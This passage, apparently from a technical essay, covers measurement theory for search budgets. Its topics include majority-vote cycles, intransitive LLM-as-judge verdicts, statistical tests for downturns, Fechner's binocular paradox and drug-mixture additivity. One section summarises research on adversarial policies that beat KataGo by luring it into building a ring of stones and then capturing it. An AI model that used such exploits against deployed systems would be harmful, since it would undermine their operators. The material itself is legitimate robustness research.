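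The proof for three budgets (small, medium and large) uses the fact that any two majorities of tasks share at least one task. Suppose small beats medium on most tasks, medium beats large on most, and large beats small on most. Then at least one task ranks large above small and small above medium. Medium comes last on that task, so the task's curve falls and then rises. If the cycle runs the other way, at least one task ranks small above large and large above medium, so medium is again last. Longer cycles need no separate proof, because when every pair of budgets has a winner, any cycle includes three budgets that form a cycle themselves.

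By the same argument, if each task's curve rises, falls, or rises and then falls, the majority ranking also has one of these shapes. One can then test the ranking for positivity and monotonicity as one would a single task's curve. Its best budget is the median of the tasks' best budgets. For example, if five tasks peak at 2, 8, 8, 64 and 256 draws, a budget of 8 draws beats every other budget by a majority.

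With an even number of tasks, tied votes can break weak order even without a fall-and-rise curve. If only tasks A and B count, 4 draws beat 16, yet both tie with 1. A fall-and-rise curve also doesn't guarantee a cycle. If all three tasks had task C's curve, the majority ranking would be the same as task C's.

Gordienko and colleagues measured how often majority voting gives a transitive ranking in practice, with models in place of budgets and criteria in place of tasks. It did so in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Cycles were more common when the criteria measured different things. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the majority ranking was transitive in only 80.84% of cases.

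### Cycles among game-playing programs

Game-playing programs are a natural place to look for cycles because their results come from head-to-head matches. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) splits a table of results into a transitive part, given by each program's average performance, and a cyclic part that those averages can't explain.

Suppose programs A, B and C have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, and a cyclic part of size c favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. If p is the probability of winning, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), and here they are

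- 1 + c for A against B,
- 1 + c for B against C,
- 2 − c for A against C.

If c is 1, A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, but A beats C only 73% of the time. The ratings alone can't produce these results, but A still ranks first and C last. A cycle appears only when c exceeds 2. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) states more generally that intransitivity occurs when the cyclic part dominates the transitive part.

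In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed that cycles are most common among players of middling skill and rarer towards the top and bottom, and tested this on nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. Those amateurs would have no chance against KataGo in normal play, so the three form a cycle, even though a program that plays far better than any human should have been nearly free of cycles. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

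More search helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested versions of KataGo that had trained against such attacks, and a new program with a different type of neural network, by training new opponents against each. In the table, visits measure how much the program under attack searches before each move.

| Program under attack | Opponent's win rate |
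|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million, 72% at ten million |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on earlier attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| The same program, with a different opponent | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The figures for a million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move, the 2022 program still lost most games, so the cycle remained. If an opponent wins less than half its games against the program it attacks, there is no cycle with that opponent, although the weakness may still matter.

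These cycles occur between different players, not between different search budgets for the same player. More search made KataGo stronger both against this opponent and in normal play, so the cycles give no reason to doubt the ranking of its search budgets.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model which of two answers is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found intransitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The second rate is close to that of a judge that tossed a coin for each pair, which would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three answers. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports intransitivity rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

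Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, causes part of the intransitivity. Xu and colleagues asked for each verdict in both orders and averaged the two, which reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge. Some remained even on instructions where the order changed no verdict. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.60 without the models with strong position biases.

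Semiorders allow many of the other violations. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models judge two collections of school texts, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts. They found no strict cycles. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. Up to 4.9% had a pattern that semiorders forbid, where A beat B and B beat C but A tied with C. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, broke ties using information such as the judge's own probabilities, which cut one judge's rate of violations from 15.22% to 4.40%.

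Averaging over many questions can remove the cycles too. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) also found none in its comparison of models. But in *Close and Sort* (2026), 1,249 of 3,600 tables of judges' verdicts contained a cycle. A simple rank-two approximation kept 84% of the variation in those 1,249 tables, but only 103 of them still had a cycle after it was applied. So most of the cycles depended on the small part of the variation that the approximation left out, which could be noise or weak but genuine preferences.

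*Voting with the Graph* (2025) finds cycles in up to 6.7% of samples, even with leading judges, and treats them as mainly random errors. If so, repeating each comparison often enough should remove them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking seven models the same questions repeatedly, with different wordings and with the options in both orders. The models chose, for example, the funnier of two jokes or the larger of two cities.

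If a model had one ranking plus independent random errors, and usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices violated this rule more than chance could explain. The violations persisted when the wording and order were fixed, so more repetitions probably wouldn't remove them. A violation need not be a cycle, as the example with c = 1 shows.

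Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices come from a mixture of internally consistent rankings. In one model's mixture of city-size rankings, Denver came third in two and forty-first in another. Combining such rankings can produce a cycle in the same way as combining the three tasks. In most cases, mixtures predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking, but Chawla and colleagues could not rule out correlated errors as the explanation.

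*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) reports that the share of cyclic triples stays roughly constant as the number of items grows, whereas it shrinks towards zero in a standard model of noisy choices. This is weaker evidence for real cycles than it sounds, because the paper's smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones. A random sample has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the set it came from, whatever causes the cycles. In the standard model, by contrast, each new item extends the range of quality, so most triples become easy to rank.

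None of these studies had judges compare different search budgets. The risk of intransitive verdicts is probably highest when budgets give similar results, since GPT-4-Turbo gave such verdicts about twice as often for three closely matched models as for three clearly different ones.

### What can still be measured when cycles are real

One can still rate each budget by its average performance against the others, and report the size of the cyclic part separately. The ratings give a weak order, but they depend on the opponents. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by win rate against a single baseline, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout. Ratings based on matches between all pairs agreed better with human rankings.

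Even then, duplicates can distort the ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second copy of rock raises paper's average and lowers that of scissors. To avoid this, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which measures each player against an optimal mixture of opponents. By that measure, rock, paper and scissors still tie when rock is duplicated. However, the evaluation may use only a few tasks, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari games, Breakout and Space Invaders got zero weight.

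A cycle may also affect only part of the ranking. If 64 draws lost to 1, 4 and 16 by a majority, one could still rule out 64 and keep the other three as a shortlist. Gordienko and colleagues recommend the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the method ruled out at least one model.

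If a cycle comes from combining tasks, each task still has its own ranking. If accuracy on a task falls with every extra draw, as it might on task A, the effect of the draws can even be measured on an additive scale with negative numbers.

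## How can one tell from data which axiom failed?

When more search makes results worse, seven checks, made in order, can usually identify the failed axiom. The order matters because a later check can mislead if an earlier one is skipped. For example, if the measured accuracies are mostly noise, an addition that seems to help one search and hurt another is not evidence of a failed axiom.

### 1. Fix the objects, the ranking and the operation

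Suppose a team draws answers from two language models, A and B, pools them and returns the answer with the highest score. Right answers outscore plainly wrong ones, but some wrong answers are deceptive and score higher still. Half of A's answers are right and half are plainly wrong. Of B's answers, 60% are right, 10% plainly wrong and 30% deceptive. The search succeeds if its batch contains at least one right answer and no deceptive ones, so with x draws from A and y from B its accuracy is

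0.7ʸ − 0.5ˣ × 0.1ʸ.

| | No draws from B | 1 draw from B | 2 draws from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws from A | – | 60% | 48% |
| 1 draw from A | 50% | 65% | 48.5% |
| 2 draws from A | 75% | 67.5% | 48.75% |

If the objects are draws from B alone, every extra draw lowers accuracy, from 60% to 48% to 34%. Only positivity fails, and an additive scale with negative numbers still fits. If the objects also include draws from A, adding one draw from B to one draw from A raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, but adding it to two draws from A lowers accuracy from 75% to 67.5%, which no additive scale allows. Each conclusion is correct for its own set of objects, so the team has to choose the objects before it looks at the results, along with the ranking (here, average accuracy on a fixed set of problems) and the operation (here, pooling).

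### 2. Check that the fall is real

Measured curves often turn down by chance, because the best of several noisy results is usually a lucky one. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% at each of eight budgets, and a team tests each budget on 1,000 new problems. On average, the highest-scoring budget will beat the mean of the others by about 2.5 percentage points. The team can remove this bias by choosing the peak on half of the problems and testing for a fall on the other half.

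Toxicologists have the same difficulty with dose-response curves that appear to change direction. For the European Food Safety Authority, a team led by Beausoleil collected curves of this kind from studies with at least five dose groups. As More, Benford and colleagues (2021) explain in *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses on EFSA's human health risk assessments*, the team asked six questions about each curve:

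1. Could random variation around a flat line explain it?
2. Could random variation around a curve that only rises or only falls explain it?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the change in one of the directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve too steep or too shallow to be biologically plausible?
6. Does it have more or fewer than two directions?

Each "no" counted as a checkpoint passed. The team used statistical tests to answer the first two questions and judged the rest by eye from plots with confidence intervals. Of 179 animal data sets, 10 passed all six checkpoints and 36 passed five. In most of the data sets, a single outlying dose group probably caused the apparent reversal. The team had searched for studies that reported signs of a reversal, so these figures indicate how reliable such reports are but provide little information about how common reversals are.

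Most of the questions also apply to search. The one about outliers is probably the most useful, since a real fall should also appear at neighbouring budgets. If accuracy dips at 64 draws but not at 48 or 96, the team should repeat the measurement before trying to explain it. The question about directions doesn't apply, because true best-of-n accuracy can rise, fall and rise again.

A second team, led by Chevillotte, resampled the same data to get 10,000 versions of each curve and checked how often the direction changed significantly between doses. The same method works for search if one resamples problems instead of animals. But More and colleagues warn that statistics alone can't settle the question. Curves with and without a turn often fit the same data about equally well, and a test on a single study doesn't account for whether an independent study found the same thing.

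Researchers often test for a turning point by fitting a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and checking whether c differs significantly from zero. A significant c shows that the relationship is curved, but not that it changes direction. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average top score of n draws is n/(n + 1), which rises with every draw. Yet the best-fitting quadratic over one to ten draws peaks at 0.907 after 8.2 draws and falls to 0.885 at ten. This happens because a quadratic can't level off, so it turns down when it is fitted to a steep rise followed by a flatter stretch. With enough data, c would be highly significant even though the true curve never falls.

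In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) describes this error in a published claim that people are most creative with moderate use of AI. The study compared 188 workers' ratings of their own AI use, on a seven-point scale, with their supervisors' ratings of their creativity. Its fitted quadratic turned down at high levels of use. But 38% of the ratings of AI use were between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% were between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn left out the ratings below 2, the downturn disappeared, although the data at the high end hadn't changed.

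Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, test the slope at both ends of the data instead. They conclude that a curve rises and then falls only if its fitted slope is significantly positive at the low end and significantly negative at the high end. In their example, on income and inequality in 29 countries, the absolute t-value was 2.89 for the squared term but only 1.85 for the slope at the high end, so the evidence that the curve turns down was weaker than the evidence that it bends. This test still depends on the fitted shape being right. The quadratic fitted to n/(n + 1) slopes down at ten draws, so with enough data the test would detect a fall even though n/(n + 1) always rises.

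*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) introduced the two-lines test, which doesn't assume a shape for the curve. The test fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, and reports a turn only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each estimates only the average slope in its own range. The procedure for choosing the breakpoint favours the weaker line, which makes real turns easier to detect. *Two Lines*, the 2018 published version, reports that quadratic regression can produce false positives 100% of the time, for example by finding a turn in y = log(x). On the creativity data, the two-lines test found no significant turn (p = 0.81).

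Neither of these tests is meant for curves that turn more than once. A team that can choose its own search budgets doesn't need a fitted curve, because it can pick a low, a middle and a high budget in advance and test whether the middle one gives better outcomes than both of the others. To refute only positivity, it just needs to confirm that outcomes get worse from one budget to a larger one.

Small falls take many problems to detect. If each budget gets its own set of problems, the standard formula for the number of problems per budget is

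N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 60% to 57%, this is 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.245)/0.0009, or about 4,200 problems. With 500 problems per budget, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 16%.

Testing both budgets on the same problems reduces this number, because some problems are easy or hard for both, and that variation then cancels out. Let b be the share of problems that only the smaller budget gets right, and c the share that only the larger one gets right. The formula becomes

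N = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

If b is 9% and c is 6%, the fall is still three points, but about 1,300 problems are enough. For best-of-n, a team can reduce the number of problems further by reusing draws. If it adds 10 draws to an existing batch of 50, the winner changes only one time in six on average, so b + c can't be much above 17%. The number of problems needed doesn't fall if the two budgets' results on the same problem are unrelated.

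### 3. Look for cycles, unless the ranking is an average

A team that ranks budgets by average accuracy doesn't need to check for cycles, since averages never form one. If a judge compares results head to head, the team should have the judge compare every pair of budgets repeatedly, with the answers shown in both orders, and then check each set of three budgets for a cycle. Seven budgets contain 35 such sets, and a judge answering at random would produce cycles in almost nine of them on average. A cycle therefore counts only if repeated comparisons confirm each of its three verdicts.

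A test for cycles cannot use each budget's total wins, because win counts always form a weak order, which has no cycles. The remaining checks still work after a confirmed cycle, because each compares only two results at a time.

### 4. Add the same search from several starting points

The team now makes the same addition to different searches and records whether each result gets better or worse. If associativity and monotonicity both hold, the effect has the same sign in every search, by the sign lemma. In the example with two models, adding a draw from B improves the result of a search with one draw from A but worsens the result of a search with two, so at least one of these axioms fails.

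If the addition hurts every time, only positivity is known to fail.

To establish a change of sign, both the gain at one budget and the loss at another must be statistically significant. Suppose both effects are changes of three percentage points near 60%, and the team tests them on separate sets of problems. With 4,200 problems per budget, the team has an 80% chance of detecting each effect but only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising the chance of detecting both to 80% takes about 5,600 problems per budget.

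Starting points on either side of the suspected peak are the most informative. Adding several draws at a time also helps, because a single draw changes very little once the batch is big.

### 5. Rank two searches, add the same search to both, and rank them again

This checks monotonicity directly and can find failures that the previous check misses. One draw from B beats one draw from A, by 60% to 50%. Adding another draw from A to each raises B to 65% and A to 75%, which reverses the order. Monotonicity therefore fails, even though the added draw helped both searches and so its effect didn't change sign.

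This check matters most when there is more than one kind of search. If every budget is just a number of identical draws, the team only needs to know the effects of single draws.

If the difference between the two searches shrinks to a tie instead of reversing, monotonicity still fails, but only in the milder way seen in saturation. To distinguish a tie from a small remaining difference, the team needs to show that any difference lies within a narrow margin, such as one percentage point, not merely that it isn't statistically significant.

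### 6. Swap searches that tie

If two searches tie and monotonicity holds, either can replace the other in any combination without changing the rank of the result. Suppose a third model, C, is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all plainly wrong. One draw from C ties with one draw from B. Adding a draw from A to each raises accuracy to 80% with C but only to 65% with B, because a deceptive answer from B still beats a right one from A.

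However, measured ties are never exact, so C might have been slightly better than B from the start, and monotonicity would then allow any gap in C's favour after the addition. The team can rule this out by making B slightly better than C before the addition. If B is right 62% of the time, with 8% of its answers plainly wrong and 30% deceptive, it beats C by two points before the addition but loses by 66% to 80% afterwards, a full reversal that doesn't depend on an exact tie.

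The swap is useful mainly for finding reversals, because searches that tie can differ greatly in what they contribute to a combination.

### 7. Ask whether grouping matters

Pooling draws is associative, but other ways of combining searches may not be. To test one, the team combines the same three searches in both groupings and compares the results.

For example, a judge might choose between the answers from two searches, and then between the chosen answer and the answer from a third. Suppose the judge prefers answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the judge compares X and Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If the judge compares Y and Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. The final answer depends on the grouping, so associativity fails.

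As with averaging, a sign change in the fourth check then no longer shows that monotonicity fails. A reversal in the fifth check still shows this, because it is inconsistent with monotonicity whether or not grouping matters.

### The checks in one table

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fall real? | It disappears on retesting | No evidence that any axiom fails |
| | It holds up | Positivity fails |
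| Do the comparisons form a cycle? | Yes, and every verdict in it holds up | Weak order fails, so no numerical scale exists |
| | No, or the ranking is an average | No evidence against weak order |
| What does the same addition do from different starting points? | It always hurts | So far only positivity fails, and a scale with negative numbers may exist |
| | It helps some searches and hurts others | Monotonicity or associativity fails, so no additive scale exists |
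| What happens to a ranking when the same search joins both sides? | It reverses | Monotonicity fails |
| | The difference shrinks to a tie | Monotonicity fails, but its weaker form may hold |
| Can tied searches replace each other? | No, the combined results differ | Monotonicity probably fails; a reversal nearby would confirm it |
| Does grouping change the result? | Yes | Associativity fails, and a change of sign is no evidence against monotonicity |
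| | No | Any change of sign shows that monotonicity fails |

A single secure violation refutes an axiom, but a pass covers only the combinations that the team tested.

### Fechner's paradox

Vision researchers used a test of this kind to find out which axiom fails when adding dim light to one eye makes an object look darker. Gustav Fechner described this effect in 1861. If someone looks at an object with both eyes, with a dark filter over one, and then closes the filtered eye, the object looks brighter even though less light reaches the eyes.

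Levelt (1965), in *Binocular brightness averaging and contour information*, had observers adjust the light in one eye until a disc looked as bright as a comparison disc that was equally bright in both eyes. Over most of the range, the brightness they saw depended on a weighted average of the two eyes' luminances (light intensity as measured by an instrument, in candelas per square metre). For an observer with no dominant eye, 20 units in one eye and 40 in the other look as bright as 30 in both. The rule did not hold when one eye received very little light.

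Levelt attributed this to edges. An eye that sees an edge gets more weight, and the other eye gets less. In one experiment, the left eye saw a luminance of 250 and the right eye 25. When only the brighter field contained a circle, observers matched the area inside the circle to an average luminance of 219.5. When only the dimmer field contained one, they matched the area inside it to 76.

A closed eye sees no edges, so the other eye gets nearly all the weight. Suppose an object has a luminance of 100, a filter over one eye lets through 10% of the light, and both eyes have equal weight when open. With both eyes open, the object looks like 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 units. With the filtered eye closed, it looks like nearly 100. It may not look like the full 100, because Fechner found no paradox with filters that let through almost all the light.

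### Forty-nine pairs of lights

In *Binocular brightness combinations*, de Weert and Levelt (1974) asked whether any additive rule could describe how the two eyes combine light. They allowed each eye its own scale, so the rule only had to assign numbers to the left-eye and right-eye luminances whose sums ordered all the combinations correctly. This method, called conjoint measurement, needs only a ranking of the combinations.

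The experiment used seven luminances (0, 10, 20, 31, 50, 63 and 79), which gave 49 pairings of a left-eye light with a right-eye light. In each trial, one of two trained observers, S and W, saw two small discs side by side for half a second, each formed from one pairing, and said which was brighter. The observers called the discs equal in 2% to 3% of trials. Each observer made all 49 × 49 = 2,401 comparisons, with five seconds between trials to keep the eyes adapted to the same level of light.

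De Weert and Levelt ranked the pairings by how many comparisons each one won. A ranking by win counts can't contain cycles, so they assumed weak order and didn't test it.

Under an additive rule that gives brighter lights higher numbers, increasing the light in one eye while keeping the other eye's light the same never lowers a pairing's rank. De Weert and Levelt found 22 violations of this order for S and 29 for W, nearly all involving zero light in one eye. Their fitted model for S ranks the pairings from 1 (darkest) to 49 (brightest). In it, a luminance of 79 in the left eye with a dark right eye has rank 46. With 10 in the right eye, the rank drops to 30, and it doesn't exceed 46 until the right eye receives 63.

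Adding dim light to one eye lowers brightness when the other eye sees a bright light, but raises it when the other eye is dark. No additive rule can fit, because the effect of the same addition changes sign. If zero light always looked brighter than dim light, de Weert and Levelt could have kept the additive rule by moving zero higher in the order, much as negative numbers keep the scale for a search that always makes outcomes worse. They tried reordering the levels, but this removed few violations and caused many more failures in a further test of additivity.

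They then left out the zero level, which left 36 pairings, and the order violations almost vanished. But a consistent order doesn't guarantee an additive rule, so they also tested a condition called double cancellation. Write (a, p) for luminance a in the left eye and p in the right. The condition says that

if (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q), then (a, r) ≽ (c, p).

If a sum f(left) + g(right) determines each pairing's brightness rank, the first two comparisons mean that f(a) + g(q) ≥ f(b) + g(p) and f(b) + g(r) ≥ f(c) + g(q). Adding these inequalities and cancelling f(b) and g(q) gives f(a) + g(r) ≥ f(c) + g(p), which is the third comparison. Fewer than 5% of these tests failed strongly for either observer. The best-fitting scales were also nearly linear in luminance, which agrees with Levelt's earlier averages.

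With only two observers, the experiment can't show how much people vary. But the pairings without zero light serve as a control for noise. The same observers judged them in the same sessions and produced almost no violations, so random error is an unlikely explanation for the 22 and 29.

### What changed and what stayed

De Weert and Levelt kept luminance as the measure of the light entering each eye. They changed the rule for combining the two eyes, replacing fixed weights with weights that depend on how strongly each eye responds. If l and r are the responses of the left and right eyes, the weights are l/(l + r) and r/(l + r). Leaving aside eye dominance, the combined brightness is then

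(l² + r²)/(l + r).

If the left eye's response is 4 and the right eye's is 0, the brightness is 4. Raising the right eye's response to 1 lowers the brightness to 17/5 = 3.4, and raising it to 4 brings the brightness back to 4. By this formula, brightness is lowest when the weaker response is about 41% of the stronger one.

This also explains why the violations nearly disappeared without zero light. Each eye's response grows as a power of luminance, and the best-fitting power for S was 0.25. If one eye sees a luminance of 79, S's curve is lowest when the other eye sees about 2.3. The dimmest nonzero light was 10, so all the nonzero levels were on the rising part of that curve. For W, with a power of about 0.45, the lowest point would be near 11, close to the dimmest nonzero light. The experiment therefore supports an additive rule only over the range that de Weert and Levelt tested, and a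 light of 1 or 2 units might have produced the paradox too.

The new rule's predicted order closely matched the observed order (rank correlations of 0.97 for S and 0.96 for W). The rule made fewer wrong predictions than three versions of an earlier model by Engel, though it had two more adjustable parameters.

Billock, Dougherty and colleagues trace this kind of average to Erwin Schrödinger, who proposed it in 1926. In *Multisensory-inspired modeling and neural correlates for two key binocular interactions* (2024), they applied his formula to 35 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The neurons were chosen because they fired faster for two eyes than for the weaker eye alone, but slower than for the stronger eye alone, so some kind of average was bound to fit. Schrödinger's formula, which has no adjustable numbers, overestimated the firing rates by 8%, and its predictions correlated with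 them at 0.98. An average that weighted each eye by its reliability did much worse. For barely visible lights, they found a different rule, in which a second eye strengthens the response.

Other models produce a similar average through gain control, in which each eye reduces the signal from the other before the brain adds the two. *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination* also links Schrödinger's formula to gain control. Ding and Levi (2017) used such a model in *Binocular combination of luminance profiles* to explain brightness matches by four observers. The paradox was strongest for the brightest discs on the darkest background. On lighter backgrounds it weakened, and the eye with the larger change in light increasingly determined the result alone. If that eye determines the result completely, adding dim light to the other eye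 leaves brightness unchanged instead of reducing it, which still violates positivity.

In *Binocular combination in the autonomic nervous system*, Segala, Bruno and colleagues (2026) applied a model of this kind to the pupil, which changes size as a light flickers. They tested 24 people with each of four kinds of flicker. When overall brightness flickered, the pupil responded more strongly to two eyes than to one. When the flicker affected only melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in some cells of the retina, the response was the same for one eye and two. When the flicker changed only the balance between the cones for long and medium wavelengths, the response was weaker for two eyes than for one.

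In a simplified version of the model, one rule can give all three results. Suppose that at high contrast an eye sends a signal of 1 when it alone sees the flicker, and each eye sends 1/(1 + ω) when both see it, where ω is the strength of the suppression between the eyes. The two signals add up to 2/(1 + ω), so a second eye strengthens the response if ω is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ω equals 1, and weakens it if ω is above 1.

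## What did other sciences do when more of a quantity gave less of its effect?

Vision researchers kept luminance as the measure of light, even though Fechner's paradox means that more light can look darker. Toxicologists, nutritionists and physicists have met similar reversals, and they too usually kept their measure of the amount but stopped ranking amounts by their effect. They could do this because they had another way to measure the amount, such as weighing a drug before anyone takes it.

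### A drug combined with itself

Two milligrams of a drug plus three milligrams make five milligrams, whatever the drug does to a patient, so each drug's dose has its own additive scale. Doses of different drugs are harder to add, because one milligram of one drug may have as much effect as ten of another.

The usual solution, Loewe additivity, comes from the pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe. *Additive Dose Response Models* (Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes, 2018) traces it to the assumptions that a drug combined with itself acts as a larger dose of that drug and that doses with equal effects can replace each other.

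Bliss independence, a rival rule, violates the first assumption. It treats two drugs as two separate chances of an effect. Suppose 1 mg of a poison kills 10% of insects and 2 mg kills 40%. Bliss's rule predicts that 1 mg combined with another 1 mg of the same poison will kill 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, instead of 40%.

Loewe's rule starts from the doses X₁ and X₂ at which each drug alone has a given effect. If the drugs don't interact, a mixture of x₁ and x₂ has that same effect when

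x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ = 1.

For example, if 10 mg of drug A or 40 mg of drug B relieves a headache, then 5 mg of A with 20 mg of B should relieve it too, because each supplies half of what is needed.

This reasoning assumes that if 40 mg of B can replace 10 mg of A, then 20 mg of B can replace 5 mg of A. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose drug A's effect equals its dose and drug B's effect equals the square of its dose. Suppose also that someone takes two units of A with one unit of B.

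- One unit of B has the same effect as one unit of A. Converting B into A gives three units of A, with an effect of 3.
- Two units of A have the same effect as 1.41 units of B. Converting A into B gives 2.41 units of B, with an effect of 5.8.
- Loewe's equation gives an effect of 4, because four units of A or two of B would have that effect alone, and 2/4 + 1/2 = 1.

Lederer and colleagues prove that the two conversions always agree only if the ratio of equal-effect doses is the same at every level of effect, so that one drug acts like a diluted form of the other. All three predictions then coincide, and any mixture has a single additive dose, x₁ + c·x₂, where c is the exchange rate. This condition mostly failed in two collections of drug pairs classed as non-interacting. Two drugs can therefore each have an additive dose without sharing a common one, even if a larger dose of either drug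 always has a larger effect.

Mixing a substance with itself also shows how much error an experiment contains. *Acute and additive toxicity of ten photosystem-II herbicides to seagrass* tested two such mixtures, diuron with diuron and atrazine with atrazine. If each component's dose is written as a fraction of the dose that produces the half-maximal effect alone, Loewe's rule says the mixture should reach that effect when the fractions add up to 1. The measured sums were 0.90 to 0.95. A deviation of 5% to 10% from 1 in a mixture of two different herbicides is therefore weak evidence that they interact.

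### When low doses stimulate and high doses harm

Many poisons stimulate growth at low doses, an effect called hormesis. *Predicting hormesis in mixtures of herbicidal compounds* (Belz and Duke, 2018) reports that it has been recorded with almost every class of herbicide, and that plants typically grow 30% to 60% more than untreated ones at the best dose. Most effects then correspond to two doses, one on each side of the peak, and Loewe's equation doesn't determine which to use.

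*Defining an additivity framework for mixture research in inducible whole-cell biosensors* (Martin-Betancor, Ritz and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem using cyanobacteria engineered to glow when exposed to heavy metals. More metal produces more light until the metal begins to poison the cells. The table gives the results for zinc, with light measured relative to unexposed cells.

| Zinc (micromoles per litre) | 1.50 | 2.43 | 3.34 |
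|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40.79 | 79.31 | 40.79 |
| Position on the curve | −50 | 0 | +50 |

Both 1.50 and 3.34 units of zinc give a light of 40.79. Suppose someone mixes half of each dose. With 1.50 and 3.34 as the reference doses in Loewe's equation, 0.75/1.50 + 1.67/3.34 = 1, so the equation predicts a light of 40.79 for the mixture. But the mixture is 2.42 units of zinc, which gives almost the brightest light possible.

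Two doses that produce equal light also can't replace each other, as with the budgets of one and six draws. Adding 0.93 units to the smaller dose nearly doubles the light, while adding the same amount to the larger dose dims it further.

### Treating dose and effect separately

Belz, Cedergreen and Sørensen (2008), in *Hormesis in mixtures*, considered separately which dose of a mixture stimulates growth most and how large that stimulation is. They applied Loewe's rule only to the dose. Suppose compound A works best at a dose of 2 and raises growth to 130% of normal, while compound B works best at 6 and raises it to 150%. By Loewe's rule, a half-and-half mixture should work best at a total dose of 3, because 1.5/2 + 1.5/6 = 1. For the size of the peak, they proposed a straight line between the two compounds' peaks, which gives 140%.

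They tested this on six data sets of lettuce roots and duckweed. When Loewe's rule correctly predicted the doses that inhibit growth, it also predicted the dose that stimulated growth most and the dose at which stimulation disappeared. The straight line for peak size fitted four of the six data sets reasonably well. This line has less theory behind it than the rule for doses, and Belz and Duke note that no mechanistic model of peak size exists.

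The method also requires both compounds to show hormesis when tested alone. Belz and Duke describe five experiments with the herbicides glyphosate and pelargonic acid in which hormesis did not always appear. In one of them, neither herbicide stimulated lettuce roots alone but a mixture of the two did, so there was no single-compound peak from which to predict the mixture's best dose.

Martin-Betancor and colleagues went further and replaced effect with position on the curve. They gave the peak the position 0, the rising side negative positions and the falling side positive ones. The two zinc doses that produce the same amount of light now have different positions, −50 and +50, so they are no longer interchangeable in the equation. Position always increases with the zinc dose, even when the cells glow less.

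For mixtures, they applied Loewe's equation to doses at the same position, and then an equation of the same form to the amounts of light. They checked both by mixing zinc with zinc, cadmium with cadmium and copper with copper, and the predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. This test can't show which rule for effect sizes is right, because both halves of a zinc-zinc mixture have a peak of 79.31, and any kind of average of the two is also 79.31. They nevertheless took the match to show that their rule was right and that Belz and colleagues' was inaccurate.

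Mixtures of different metals are a harder test. Martin-Betancor and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of six metals. Pairs drawn from zinc, cadmium, silver and copper were mostly close to additive, but several pairs containing mercury, cobalt or silver were not. Their criterion was lenient, since it allowed errors of up to a factor of two in an index. The index also multiplies the error for dose by the error for effect, so the two can cancel. A mixture with errors of 0.5 for dose and 2 for effect would count as perfectly additive, although both predictions were wrong.

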